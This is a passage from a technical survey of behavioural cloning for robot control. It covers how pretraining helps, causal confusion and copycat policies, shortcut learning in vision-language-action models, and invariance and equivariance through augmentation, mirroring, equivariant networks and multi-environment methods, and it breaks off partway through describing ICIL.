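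Pretraining helps most when demonstrations are scarce. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026) compared four policies on one pick-and-place task with a low-cost arm. A pretrained vision-language-action model did far better than the others with a few dozen demonstrations, but a small transformer trained from scratch did at least as well with 100 or more. Pretraining did not guarantee success, since the largest model's success rate ranged from 4 to 65 per cent depending on which of its weights the researchers trained.

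Results from *MESA* (2026), a benchmark with many tasks, are consistent with this. A diffusion policy without a pretrained vision-language network succeeded in 1.1 per cent of runs on average. When trained on a single task, the policy did reasonably well with 1,000 demonstrations but much worse with 100. It failed completely when it was trained on other tasks at the same time. The paper's likely explanation is that the policy was poor at combining images with instructions, so recognising objects may be only part of what pretraining provides.

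With plenty of data, the advantage can disappear. *VLA Adaptation with Real and Simulated Data* (2026) studied a robot moving chess pieces and found that, after 10,000 simulated demonstrations, a model without *π0.5*'s pretraining on robot data did as well as one with it. That experiment didn't isolate pretraining on images, but Shcherba and colleagues tested this directly by training three cloning methods on their five tasks with three different encoders. A small convolutional encoder trained from scratch came first in ten of the 15 combinations of method and task, ahead of pretrained DINOv2 and DINOv3 encoders adapted to the tasks. For one method on the sphere task, the success rates were 51 per cent from scratch, 21 with DINOv2 and 38 with DINOv3.

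These tests used 10,000 episodes per task and the same rendering in training and testing, so they were unlikely to reveal the benefit of pretraining encoders on more varied images. The encoder's design may also matter as much as its pretraining. In *Behavioral Cloning for Robotic Connector Assembly* (2026), convolutional encoders achieved up to seven or eight times the success rate of transformer encoders, and the cloned policy reached 92.8 per cent with 300 demonstrations.

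When the scene's appearance does change, the best encoder depends on the kind of change. *Ego Guidance* (2026) describes a policy that learns to predict the features of a future image as well as the action, and compares features from six pretrained encoders on simulated tasks with seven kinds of alteration. Average success was almost the same for the top three, at 76.2 per cent with SigLIP2, 75.6 with Qwen-ViT and 74.9 with DINOv2. But DINOv2 did best with sensor noise and rearranged objects, while Qwen-ViT did best with new lighting and background textures.

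## Policies that rely on the wrong features

A network can use anything in its input that predicts the expert's action, including features the expert ignored. This does no harm as long as the feature keeps predicting the right action, but it can stop doing so when the learner takes control or the environment changes.

### The brake light

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with a car whose camera view includes the dashboard, where a light comes on when the driver brakes. One network trains on the full image, and another of the same design trains with the dashboard masked. Both reach a low training loss, but only the second drives well. The first has learned to brake when the light is on. The light is an effect of braking rather than a reason for it, but it predicts braking because drivers usually brake for more than an instant.

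Suppose a driver brakes for 20 frames at a time, with 180 frames of ordinary driving in between, and a dashboard light shows whether the driver was braking in the previous frame. A policy that brakes exactly when the light is on is wrong in one per cent of frames, once when braking starts and once when it ends. A policy that responds to the road but brakes a few frames early or late might be wrong in three per cent. The first policy has the lower error, but when it drives the car, it never brakes, because the light comes on only after it has braked.

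The same can happen in the five-by-five maze if an arrow in the corner of the picture shows the robot's last move. Two rules then fit all eight recorded moves with a loss of zero. The position rule is to go right along the bottom row and up the right-hand column. The arrow rule is to start by going right and then repeat the last move, except at e1, where the robot goes up. Suppose the robot once tries to go up from c1 by mistake, and a wall blocks it. The position rule then takes it right, as in the demonstrations, but the arrow rule makes it push against the wall until the run ends.

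### Observing a feature and setting it

De Haan and colleagues divide the observation into variables X₁ to Xₙ. Some cause the expert's action A, and the rest are *nuisance factors*, which change the observation but not the right action. The previous state and action, together called Z, influence all these variables and influence A through its true causes. Z is therefore a *confounder*, a common cause that makes nuisance factors correlate with A.

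Causal inference distinguishes observing a variable's value from setting it, written do(X). In the recordings above, the driver brakes in 95 per cent of the frames in which the light is on. If somebody rewired the light to come on at random, the driver would brake in ten per cent of frames, whether the light was on or off.

A policy that matches p(A|do(X)), the expert's response when somebody sets the observation from outside, is robust to changes in the states it encounters. De Haan and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, a model can match this response for every X only if it has identified the right causes. Setting X cuts its connection to Z, so only the true causes still affect A.

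### Experiments that reveal the previous action

De Haan and colleagues tested the effect on two simulated control tasks, MountainCar and Hopper, and on the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. In one version of each task, the input included the expert's previous action, either as extra numbers in the state or as a symbol drawn on the game's picture. In the comparison version, random noise replaced the extra numbers, and the pictures had no symbol. Both versions used the same demonstrations and network designs.

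Policies in both versions reached almost zero error on held-out demonstrations. With more demonstrations, the control policies approached the expert's reward. The policies that received the previous action needed many more demonstrations to do as well, or failed completely. In Pong, they had a lower held-out loss than the control policies but earned less reward.

De Haan and colleagues also cite Wang and colleagues' study of driving in the game Grand Theft Auto V. Adding the car's past positions to the input lowered the prediction error on held-out driving from 0.989 to 0.834, but on average interventions rose from 1.30 to 2.94 and collisions from 3.38 to 6.49. This is consistent with the brake-light account but doesn't prove it, because a longer input can also differ from the training data in more ways.

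### Searching for the true causes

With n variables there are 2ⁿ possible sets of causes. De Haan and colleagues search them as follows:

1. They train one network on the demonstrations while a random mask hides some of the variables. The network also receives the mask, so it learns a policy for every set.
2. They run the policy with different masks and record the total reward of each run. Alternatively, they ask the expert for the right action in states where the masked policies disagree most.
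3. They use linear regression to estimate how much each variable helps, try the more promising masks more often, and keep the best one.

In MountainCar and Hopper, this search found the true causes after tens of runs and closed most of the gap to the control policies. Asking the expert closed only part of the gap, but it needed far fewer queries than DAgger, which took hundreds of queries in MountainCar and tens of thousands in Hopper to reach similar rewards.

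The search needs variables that each represent one thing, and pixels don't, so for the Atari games de Haan and colleagues first trained a network to compress each picture into 30 or 50 numbers. Searching by reward then removed the symbol's harmful effect in Pong and UpNDown, but asking the expert did not work in any of the games. Mixing up MountainCar's variables lowered the reward from −137 to −145 when searching by reward and from −140 to −165 when asking the expert.

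The recordings alone were not enough to identify the causes. In MountainCar, a nuisance factor shared 0.654 bits of information with the expert's action, which falls between the 0.377 and 0.707 bits shared by two true causes. A standard test checks whether a variable adds information about the action once the previous state and action are known. Because the previous state and action already determine the current state, none of the three variables added more than 0.027 bits, and the test would miss both true causes.

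### Copycat policies

The previous action is the most common misleading feature. In *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) argue that a policy tends to copy the previous action when the expert's successive actions are strongly correlated and the input reveals the earlier ones. Two successive camera frames can be enough to reveal them. When a car is waiting at a red light, a policy that repeats the last action is right in every frame except the one in which the driver sets off, but a car controlled by that policy would never set off.

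Wen and colleagues tested this on six simulated control tasks in which the policies received only joint positions from the current and previous steps. For each task, they trained a separate network to predict an action from the nine before it, once on the expert's runs and once on the clone's. The clone's actions were easier to predict in all six tasks. In Hopper, the mean squared error was 0.0086 for the expert and 0.0011 for the clone. Across the tasks, clones with more predictable actions tended to earn less reward. One walking figure fell because its right knee stayed extended, and some HalfCheetah clones never started moving.

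Dropping the earlier observation also removes useful information about speed, so it is not a good general remedy. In five of the six tasks, clones that received both observations did better than those that received only the current one.

Wen and colleagues instead trained the policy's encoder against a second network, which is trained to predict the previous action from the encoder's features. Removing all information about the previous action would also remove much of what predicts the next one. The second network therefore also receives the expert's next action, so the encoder only has to remove information that the next action doesn't already reveal. The full method, which also limits how much information the encoder passes on, raised the reward from 293 to 1,086 in Hopper and from 592 to 1,296 in Walker2d, compared with the expert's 1,780 and 2,428.

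In Hopper, the policy trained with the opponent but without this extra limit had more than ten times the plain clone's error in predicting the expert's next action, but earned more than twice its reward. The plain clone's error was low partly because it copied the expert's previous action, which works only while the expert supplies that action. Wen and colleagues found little improvement on tasks with images.

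### Cars that stop and do not start again

Copying can occur even when the input contains no history. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, trained policies in the driving simulator CARLA. The input was a single image, the car's speed and a command such as "turn left". In the recordings, a car that has stopped, for instance at a red light, usually stays still for many frames. The policies learned to associate zero speed with not accelerating, so they often failed to set off again after stopping. Codevilla and colleagues call this the *inertia problem*, and found that it caused more failures as they added training data.

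To address this, they also train the same image encoder to predict the car's speed. The encoder then has to represent visual signs of how fast the car should be moving, such as traffic lights and free road, so the policy depends less on the speed reading. They trained on ten hours of driving in one town and tested in another town with new weather. An episode was successful if the car reached its goal in time without a collision. Speed prediction raised the success rate from 66 to 90 per cent on empty roads, from 54 to 56 per cent in regular traffic and from 13 to 24 per cent in dense traffic. Some cars still failed to restart, and the small gain in regular traffic suggests that other faults mattered more there.

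### Confusion about causes, or a shift in states?

In *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) accept that clones copy the previous action but dispute the causal explanation. The policy receives the whole observation, not the brake light alone. If the observation contains everything the expert acted on, p(A|X) and p(A|do(X)) are equal for every X in the recordings. With unlimited data covering every X, and a policy class that contains the expert's policy, BC would learn the right response. They therefore attribute copying to limited data or too narrow a policy class. The remaining error is concentrated around features like the previous action, and the policy's own mistakes then feed back into those features, which makes copying a form of policy-induced shift on their account.

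The maze with the arrow supports much of this interpretation because c1 with an arrow pointing up, like b2, never appears in the demonstrations. But even unlimited data would include c1 with an upward arrow only if the expert made mistakes or somebody disturbed the robot.

Spencer and colleagues distinguish three situations, each with its own remedy:

| Situation | Remedy |
|---|---|
| The policy class contains the expert's policy | More demonstrations and a sufficiently flexible network |
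| It does not, but the expert visits every state the learner will reach | Run the learner in a simulator and give more weight to recorded states that it visits often |
| It does not, and the expert misses some of these states | Ask the expert for the right actions there, as in DAgger |

They also report that plain BC came close to the expert on most standard control tasks after 25 demonstrations, scoring 5,349 in Walker2d against the expert's 5,496. When they repeated earlier experiments in which BC had failed, including those of de Haan and colleagues, it achieved reasonable results with better optimisation and different networks. This weakens the claim that those failures were inevitable. Because BC already performed so well, these tasks could not show that reweighting the demonstrations improves on it.

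The causal explanation is strongest when the expert acts on something the learner can't see. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) treats the hazard that makes the driver brake as a possible hidden common cause of the braking and the brake light. If the driver sees a pedestrian whom the camera misses, the light is the best available sign of danger, and even unlimited recordings wouldn't change that. Once the learner is driving, its own braking turns on the light, so the light no longer gives any information about the pedestrian. Spencer and colleagues agree that a hidden cause like this would still do harm with unlimited data.

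One way to tell whether a policy fails because of a shift in states or a hidden cause is to set the observation by hand and ask the expert to act. If the expert's response differs from the one recorded for the same observation, the recordings are missing a cause. Another way is to reweight the demonstrations towards the states the learner visits. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026) points out that such methods change where the loss is measured but still train the policy to match the recorded probability of each action given the observation. They can therefore correct a shift in states, but not a prediction that depends on a hidden cause. An improvement from DAgger doesn't distinguish the two, because the expert's answers in the learner's own states can help in both cases.

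Training with more data would help show whether a policy fails because it had too few demonstrations. Park and Levine found that, even with unlimited data, adding past states to the input could lower the loss and still hurt performance, so a shortage of demonstrations can't explain every case. Their experiment doesn't show whether the policies copied previous actions or met more unfamiliar inputs.

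If the cause is hidden, the most direct remedy is to record it, such as with a second camera. If the policy relies on a visible nuisance factor, engineers can remove the factor, keep it out of the policy's features or search for a set of inputs that works without it.

### Hidden causes and noisy measurements

Sometimes the recordings contain a noisy measurement of the hidden cause, called a *proxy*. Bo and Ghassami (2026) give the example of road friction in *Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift*. An expert driver judges the friction from how the car has just behaved, while the learner receives only rough indicators such as wheel slip.

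Suppose the road is slippery 20 per cent of the time, and a sensor reports slip in 90 per cent of those cases but also in 10 per cent of cases on a dry road. When it reports slip, the probability that the road is slippery is 69 per cent, so the expert would usually brake early. If the policy is then used in a car whose sensor reports slip half the time on dry roads, the probability falls to 31 per cent, but the policy still brakes early. More recordings from the first car would only reinforce the mistake. This is a configuration shift because the sensor has changed and the learner's actions did not cause the change.

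Bo and Ghassami propose that, for each visible state, the learner should instead choose the action the expert would take most often if somebody set that state, averaged over the hidden conditions. Their method, CausIL, uses the proxies during training to estimate this action from the demonstrations, which is possible under certain conditions. The trained policy doesn't use the sensor, so a change in the sensor can't affect its actions. In tests on partly simulated hospital data, it was more robust to such changes than BC. However, it also ignores useful readings when the sensor is reliable. In the example, it would always drive as if the road were dry, because the road is dry 80 per cent of the time.

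### Joint readings that displace vision

A robot's measurements of its own joints and gripper can also become a shortcut. *When would Vision-Proprioception Policies Fail in Robotic Manipulation?* examines why policies that combine these measurements with images can do worse than policies that use images alone. In a simulated assembly task, the researchers let an image-only policy control the robot but replaced its actions with those of the combined policy for ten steps. The replacement noticeably lowered success when the robot needed vision to find its next target, but made little difference while the robot was continuing a movement.

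The gripper starts in the same place every time, so the joint readings follow similar paths in all demonstrations. The readings are a few numbers that change clearly from step to step. The network can lower its training loss faster by using them than by using small changes in an image, so its visual part learns less. The readings don't contain the object's position. When objects started outside the range of the demonstrations, policies with both inputs did worse in every task than policies with images alone. For example, the success rate in picking objects from a bin was 59 per cent with images alone and 32 per cent with both inputs.

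The remedy is to reduce the updates to the part of the network that processes joint readings around changes of movement, which gives the visual part more to learn. This raised success in the bin task with unfamiliar positions to 67 per cent, above the image-only policy. The training loss fell more slowly at first but ended lower. Training of the original combined policy had therefore settled on a poor use of both inputs, unlike that of a copycat, which gains a lower loss at the expense of performance.

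*Do You Need Proprioceptive States in Visuomotor Policies?* (2025) removes the joint readings. Its policies receive images from two wide-angle wrist cameras and predict movements relative to the current hand position. On real robots, this raised average success from zero to 85 per cent when the height changed, and from six to 64 per cent when positions changed horizontally. The method works only if the cameras show everything the task requires.

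The scale of the inputs can affect which ones a policy relies on. Park and Levine gave policies the same state information, without images, but multiplied the position coordinates by 0.1 or 10. The policies' losses were almost identical, but their success rates differed greatly.

### Shortcuts in general robot policies

Images increase the risk because they contain many details that can happen to identify the task. According to *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026), a policy can learn to rely on small differences in camera position, background or set-up between recordings instead of the instruction.

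In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) showed that a policy can choose its task from the camera viewpoint instead of the instruction. They trained the model *π0* further on demonstrations of one instruction filmed from viewpoint A and another filmed from viewpoint B. When they gave the second instruction from viewpoint A, the robot carried out the first. In a simulator, three other policies were told to put a spoon on a towel but picked up a Coke can instead. The two tasks came from different parts of Open X-Embodiment, a collection of more than a million robot recordings.

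Large collections invite such shortcuts because different laboratories record different tasks in different rooms. Xing and colleagues measure the dependence between the relevant features, such as the instruction, and the irrelevant ones, such as the viewpoint, on a scale from 0 to 1. For two equally large datasets with no viewpoints or instructions in common, it is

4 / (C + 4),

where C is the total entropy, in bits, of the viewpoints and instructions within the two datasets. If each dataset has one viewpoint and one instruction, C is 0 and the dependence is complete. With eight equally likely viewpoints and eight instructions in each, C is 12 and the dependence falls to 0.25. But the viewpoint still reveals which dataset a recording comes from, and so which eight instructions are possible. Removing that clue requires datasets that share viewpoints.

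A policy that ignores the instruction may have almost the same loss as one that uses it. *APT* (2026) proves that if the entropy of the instruction given the image is at most ε, the best policy without the instruction has a loss at most ε higher than the best policy with it. If 99 per cent of the recordings of a scene have the same instruction and the rest share another, ε is only 0.056 nats. *LangForce* (2026) reports that a model trained without instructions succeeded in 44.6 per cent of runs over 24 tasks, compared with 47.8 per cent for the same model trained with them. The test scenes closely resembled the training scenes, so the benchmark barely tested whether the robot followed instructions.

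A mismatch between the instruction and the scene can show that a policy is relying on the scene to choose its task. In *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026), policies carried out the familiar task in a scene even when the instruction was empty or asked for something else. Removing the object used in the familiar task made them more likely to follow the new instruction.

A policy can also use words as shortcuts. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a test in which the word "red" made the robot move down even when the red object was on top, because the red object had been the lower one during training. A policy that responds to its instruction may therefore not have connected the words with anything in the image. Finding the object's position in the network's internal features is not enough evidence either, because the network may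 not use that information to choose its action, as *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) notes.

These failures differ from copying because the viewpoint and the instruction stay fixed throughout the run. The robot can go wrong at the first step, before any mistake of its own has changed what it sees. Breaking the link between viewpoint and task requires recordings in which the two vary independently. Asking the expert for more actions in the original set-up wouldn't provide these.

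## Invariance: what a policy should ignore and how it can learn to

A policy that chooses its task from the camera viewpoint responds to something it should ignore. But a policy that ignores too much can't distinguish situations that need different actions. Invariance and equivariance describe how a policy should respond when something in the scene changes.

### Three changes to the maze

Let g stand for a change to the scene, such as repainting the walls. Write g·o for the picture after the change and g·a for the action that matches a in the changed scene. A policy is *invariant* to the change if

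π(a|g·o) = π(a|o)

for every picture and action, and *equivariant* if

π(g·a|g·o) = π(a|o).

Invariance is the special case of equivariance in which transforming the action leaves it unchanged (g·a = a), as Li, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *SAVLA*, a paper on robot policies that cope with rotated scenes.

How a policy should respond to a change in a maze depends on how the change affects the expert's action. Suppose the expert always takes a shortest route, and let D(s) be the fewest moves needed to reach the goal from cell s. At each step, the expert moves to the open neighbouring cell with the smallest D. Changing the wall colours leaves D the same in every cell, so the right action stays the same and the policy should be invariant to wall colour.

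Mirroring the maze from left to right moves the robot from b1 to d1 and the goal from e5 to a5. Cell d1 is now as far from the goal as b1 was. The expert's move changes from right to left, while up and down stay the same, so the policy should be equivariant.

A new layout fits neither definition. A new wall between c1 and d1 stops the robot from going right from c1, but the robot should still go up from e1, so no fixed rule for swapping actions covers both cells. Only the method of working out D for the new walls and moving to where D is smallest stays the same. A policy that works in new layouts must have learned this calculation or something that gives the same answers.

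The same change in the picture can also call for different responses, depending on its cause. If the camera is rotated by 180 degrees, the robot at a1 appears in the top right corner but should still move right in the maze. If the maze is rotated instead, so that the start is at e5 and the goal at a1, a normally mounted camera produces the same picture, but the robot should move left. No policy that receives only the picture can be right in both cases.

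One solution is to express actions in the picture's coordinates, as *Pix2Act* (2026) does for robot arms. The correct action is then "left in the picture" in both cases, and turning the picture turns the action with it. The robot's software still needs the camera's orientation to convert that action into a move in the maze.

### When colour marks the goal

Suppose that a5 and e5 have coloured tiles, one green and one red, and that the goal is always the green tile. The green tile is at e5 in 70 per cent of runs and at a5 in the rest. A policy that ignores colour receives the same input in both cases, so where the routes to a5 and e5 split, it will take the wrong one at least 30 per cent of the time, however many demonstrations it is trained on.

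Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023) prove the general version of this limit in *A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance*. An invariant classifier must give the same answer to all inputs that the change turns into one another, so its error is at least the total probability of the inputs whose right answer differs from the most common one in their group. Wang, Zhu and colleagues call a symmetry *incorrect* where it conflicts with the right answers. For example, a digit classifier that is invariant to half-turns can't tell a 6 from a 9.

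A symmetry is *extrinsic* when it turns real inputs into ones that never occur, such as an upside-down 4. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Equivariant Models in Domains with Latent Symmetry* (2022) suggests that building in such a symmetry may help learning, while Wang and colleagues show that it can also do harm. Their analysis assumes that training and test inputs come from the same distribution. But after a configuration shift, inputs that never occurred in training may become common, and a policy that responds to them correctly has an advantage.

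### Why one configuration is not enough

Demonstrations from a single configuration can't show which of its features are irrelevant. Split each picture into x, which covers the walls, the robot and the goal, and c, the colour of the walls. The argument is as follows:

1. The cloning loss depends only on the probabilities π(a|x,c) for the pairs of x and c in the recordings.
2. If the walls were always grey, the loss doesn't involve the policy's actions for any other colour.
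3. A policy that ignores colour therefore has the same loss as one that copies the expert in grey mazes and goes down whenever the walls are blue.
4. The tie can remain even if the colour varies. If the walls are blue exactly when the goal is on the left, "go left when the walls are blue" fits the recordings as well as "go left when the goal is on the left".

For each new colour, a deterministic policy could act in 4⁸ = 65,536 different ways on the eight cells of the expert's route and still have a loss of zero. The knowledge that colour doesn't matter has to come from more varied data, from the designer or from other tasks.

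Training may not choose among the tied policies at random, but it doesn't necessarily favour one that ignores the irrelevant feature. If one input to a network is zero throughout the recordings, the loss never changes the weight on that input. The weight keeps its random starting value and affects the output as soon as the input changes. Weight decay, a common technique that steadily shrinks all weights, would remove it and make the network invariant to the feature, but only because somebody chose to favour small weights. In the maze where colour marks the goal, the same choice would favour the wrong policy if all the demonstrations had the same colours.

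Even recordings from one room contain some information about what a policy should ignore, because daylight changes and cameras shake, but this covers only changes of roughly that size. Deliberately varied data has a similar limit. Demonstrations with grey and blue walls show that the difference between those two colours doesn't matter, but they don't establish how the policy should respond to red walls. Extending the result to red requires an assumption about how colours are related, such as that all of them are equally irrelevant.

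Other tasks can supply an assumption about what to ignore, for example through a pretrained encoder. If wall colour was irrelevant in a thousand earlier mazes, it is probably irrelevant in the next one. The assumption fails in the rare maze where colour marks the goal, and one demonstration with grey walls wouldn't reveal that.

### Augmentation: altered copies of the demonstrations

*Augmentation* adds altered copies of the recorded pictures to the training data. The designer chooses a set of changes, and each time training uses a pair, the software draws a change g at random. The loss becomes

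L(π) = −(1/M) Σ E_g[log π(g·a|g·o)],

where the sum runs over the M recorded pairs and E_g is the average over the possible changes. For a nuisance factor, g·a is simply a. In the maze, this means recolouring the walls in each picture and keeping the expert's move.

The most common example is the random crop, which cuts out a slightly smaller part of the picture at a random position and enlarges it to the original size. Cropping an 84-pixel-wide picture to 90 per cent of its width removes about eight pixels. In a five-by-five maze that is half a cell, so every cell stays at least partly visible. In a maze with 20 columns, the same crop can remove two whole columns, and if the goal is in them, the right move can no longer be worked out from the picture.

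*Enhancing Visual Domain Robustness in Behaviour Cloning via Saliency-Guided Augmentation* (Zhuang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares several kinds of augmentation on four simulated robot tasks with three types of policy. Colour jitter randomly changes brightness and colour. Random overlay blends the training picture with an unrelated image. The saliency-guided version estimates how strongly each pixel affects the encoder's features and blends the most influential pixels less. The table shows the crop-only policy's success rate in the original scene minus the success rate in the altered scenes, in percentage points.

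| Change in the scene | Random crop only | With colour jitter | With random overlay | With saliency-guided overlay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lighting | 39 | 10 | 2 | 1 |
| Lighting and shadows | 56 | 33 | 9 | 5 |
| Background | 72 | 64 | 26 | 19 |
| Added objects | 48 | 46 | 22 | 10 |

Colour jitter helped with new lighting but barely with new backgrounds or objects. Overlaying unrelated images helped with all four, although those images didn't look like any of the test scenes. On a real robot, overlays reduced the average shortfall for backgrounds and added objects from 71 points to 18, and the saliency-guided version reduced it to 5, but only on one simple pick-and-place task.

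Random overlay adds almost no computing time. Estimating each pixel's importance takes about 1.5 times as long as the training, though Zhuang and colleagues cut the time per batch from 0.70 to 0.22 seconds by storing and reusing earlier results. A more basic weakness is that the estimates come from the policy's own encoder, so if the encoder already relies on the background, the method will protect the background. In one task, the estimates for the front camera missed both the peg and the nut the robot was about to place on it.

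The designer can instead mark the important regions by hand. *Task-Relevant and Irrelevant Region-Aware Augmentation for Generalizable Vision-Based Imitation Learning* (2026) describes a method for farm robots that alters the crop and its surroundings differently in training images. This does not rely on the policy's own features, but the designer has to know in advance which parts of the image matter.

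Augmentation helps most with variation that the recordings lack. In an experiment with reconstructed scenes, *ExoGS* (2026) found that varying colours and viewpoints improved success the most. Varying the objects' positions added little, because the recordings already contained many positions. *A Study on Enhancing the Generalization Ability of Visuomotor Policies* (2025) reports that policies trained with one kind of visual variation did reasonably well under another, but that visual variation gave limited help when the table height changed. A different height requires different movements, and altering the images doesn't add those movements to the training data.

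### When the action label has to change

Mirroring a picture requires mirroring the action too. Suppose a policy gives "right" a probability of 0.9 at b1, but gives "left" only 0.2 in the mirrored picture. The loss is 0.11 nats on the original and 1.61 on the mirrored copy, so the copy will contribute most of the correction. If the designer forgot to change the label, training would teach the robot to move away from the goal in mirrored mazes. If half the recordings came from mirrored mazes and training flipped half of all samples without changing the labels, each picture would appear equally often with "left" and with "right", and the best fit would give each action a probability of 0.5.

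In *MirrorDuo*, Zhuang, Wang and colleagues (2026) worked out how to mirror the actions of a robot arm that can move and turn in any direction. Flipping the image left to right reverses the hand's sideways movement, reflects its rotation and leaves its forward and vertical movement unchanged. Expressing each pose relative to an earlier one makes this rule independent of the camera's position, which many datasets don't record.

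In an experiment on a real robot, the demonstrations showed a toy being moved from right to left, and the policies were tested on the mirrored task. Without any demonstrations of that task, a diffusion policy trained with mirroring succeeded in 20 per cent of 30 trials, and one trained without mirroring never succeeded. After five demonstrations from the new side, the success rates were 83 per cent with mirroring and 3 per cent without. The 20 per cent result reflects the limits of the symmetry. A robot's wrist isn't symmetrical, so a mirrored picture shows a robot that doesn't exist, and the mismatch grows when the camera is further back and shows more of the arm. Random overlay and a pretrained encoder both made the policies more tolerant of such differences.

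Mirroring also helps less as the amount of data increases. In simulation, over three long tasks and with one way of expressing actions, it raised the diffusion policy's success by 18 points with the fewest demonstrations and by two with the most. On two of the tasks, success fell slightly at 500 demonstrations. *MirrorDuo* suggests that the mirrored copies sometimes contradicted the originals, because the demonstrator could have turned the gripper either way but had chosen one direction.

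*REKI* (2026) describes the use of the technique in a large vision-language-action model. Several of the model's fine-tuning runs mirror each sample with a probability of one half, swapping the arms and their wrist cameras on a two-armed robot. The text prompt labels these samples as mirrored, so the model can still treat real and mirrored scenes differently.

The matching change can also involve time. *RESTA* (2026) plays recordings backwards to obtain demonstrations of a paired task, much as a film of a drawer opening becomes a film of it closing. The recorded actions no longer fit, so the paper replaces each one with the robot's next position in the reversed order. This works only if the physical process is reversible, which rules out pouring water or dropping an object.

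Small changes to the robot's state need new labels as well. If a walking figure leans a little further forward, repeating the recorded action may not keep it upright. Galashov, Merel and Heess (2022), in *Data augmentation for efficient learning from parametric experts*, therefore ask the expert for a new action in each altered state. For a recorded pair (s, a) and K small random disturbances δ, the loss is

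−log π(a|s) − (1/K) Σ log π(a′|s + δ), where a′ is the expert's action in s + δ.

Having the expert label invented states worked in a simulated task where the learner had to insert a peg using camera images, while plain cloning and a version that kept the old labels both failed. Like DAgger, this method provides examples of recovery, but the expert must label thousands of invented states, so in practice it has to be another program.

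A penalty can replace the extra labels. *EquiBim* (2026) adds a loss term for two-armed robots that grows when the action predicted for a mirrored scene differs from the mirror image of the action predicted for the original. This term can only make the two predictions agree, so the policy must still learn correct actions from the demonstrations. For nuisance factors, a penalty may not be worth adding. Zhuang and colleagues tested a method that penalises differences between the features of original and overlaid pictures, and it did slightly worse than training on the overlaid pictures alone.

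### Views centred on the robot

The designer can also build the knowledge into the policy's input. If the policy receives a small picture of the robot's immediate surroundings, two cells with the same surroundings produce the same input wherever they are. Each cell has four sides that are either open or blocked, so there are at most 16 different inputs, and a few demonstrations could cover all of them. But the right move in a corridor depends on which end leads to the goal, and the small picture doesn't show that.

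A better version shifts the whole maze so that the robot is always in the middle. A five-by-five maze then needs a nine-by-nine picture with an empty border so that all of the maze stays visible. The policy no longer depends on where the maze lies in the picture, but the input is larger and software has to find the robot. A camera on the robot's wrist gives a similar view without that software, but it may not show the goal.

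### Equivariant networks

An *equivariant network* satisfies π(g·a|g·o) = π(a|o) whatever values its weights have. A simple way to build one is to average over the changes. For mirroring, the new policy is

π̄(a|o) = ½ [π(a|o) + π(g·a|g·o)].

If the original network gives "right" a probability of 0.7 at b1 and "left" a probability of 0.9 in the mirrored picture, the new policy gives each of these actions a probability of 0.8. Replacing the picture with its mirror image only swaps the two terms, so the formula holds exactly, but the network has to run once for every version of the picture.

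Exact mirror symmetry can make a policy drive into an obstacle, just as averaging two routes around it can. If the obstacle is straight ahead in a perfectly symmetrical scene, the mirrored image is identical to the original. A mirror-symmetric policy that predicts a single steering angle must then choose zero, because zero is the only angle that mirroring leaves unchanged.

Rotation is harder than mirroring, because rotating a table doesn't simply rotate a tilted camera's picture of it. Li and colleagues deal with this in two stages. A small network first estimates how far the scene has turned, and the software uses the known geometry of the camera and the table to warp the picture back to a standard view. A large pretrained model then processes this picture, and an equivariant network chooses the movement. The equivariant network stores some features as plain numbers, which rotation doesn't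 affect, and others as arrows in space, which turn with the scene, and all its operations preserve this distinction.

They compared this design with augmentation on ten simulated tasks, rotating the scene by up to 30 degrees in either direction. None of the original demonstrations contained a rotated scene. The figures are success rates in per cent.

| Policy | Up to 30 degrees | 35 and 45 degrees |
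|---|---|---|
| No special treatment | 41.5 | 1.9 |
| Augmentation with warped pictures | 69.1 | 24.0 |
| Augmentation with newly rendered pictures | 74.5 | 59.2 |
| Built-in equivariance | 90.4 | 64.5 |

Neither stage was enough by itself. The warping raised the ordinary policy's success to 63.5 per cent, and the equivariant network without the warping reached 46.0. Replacing the warped view with a perfect standard view raised success to 97.3 per cent, so most of the remaining errors came from flaws in the warped view. The advantage was smaller on a set of longer tasks, where average success under rotation rose only from 22.7 to 25.4 per cent, and on a real robot, where it rose from 47.9 to 57.1.

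A program can try to learn how a picture should change when nobody can write down the rule. *MIRROR* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to transform pictures and actions together, given only that the symmetry is a rotation. A second network learns to tell the transformed steps from recorded ones, and the first learns to make them indistinguishable. Extra terms in the loss require consistency between rotations, such as two quarter-turns having the same effect as a half-turn. The program learned from 100,000 recorded steps per task.

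Averaging a cloned policy over 16 of these learned transformations raised its average success on four tasks from 80.5 to 85.1 per cent, though almost all of the gain came from two of them. Averaging over a symmetry designed by hand lowered success to 79.3 per cent, and two other methods of learning the transformation lowered it to about 71 per cent, so averaging over an inaccurate symmetry can be worse than not averaging at all. Liu and colleagues also note that if the scene has the same orientation in every recording, the program may learn a transformation that does nothing, which is consistent with the argument about single configurations.

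A policy designed to be equivariant can still fail on mirrored versions of its training tasks. *MirrorDuo* includes a diffusion policy with mirror symmetry built into its network. After training on one side of the workspace, it never succeeded on the other side in simulation. The paper attributes this to the random noise that the policy adds at each step, but the noise is as likely to push left as right, so it shouldn't favour either side. Adding mirrored copies to the training data raised success on one task to 54 per cent. If the policy had been exactly equivariant, the copies would have had the same average loss as the originals and made no difference to what it learned, so some other part of the system probably broke the symmetry. *MirrorDuo* recommends ordinary diffusion with augmentation as more practical, partly because it trains faster.

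### Learning from several environments

If demonstrations come from several configurations, a program can look for whatever stays the same across them without being told which features are irrelevant. Bica, Jarrett and van der Schaar (2023), in *Invariant Causal Imitation Learning for Generalizable Policies*, describe a method called ICIL for doing this. It divides each observation into features s, which should contain the reasons for the expert's action, and noise features η, which should contain everything else. Only s reaches the policy. The loss has five parts:

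1. The usual cloning loss, −log π(a|s).
2. An invariance term. A classifier learns to identify the environment from s, and the encoder learns to make the classifier as uncertain as possible.
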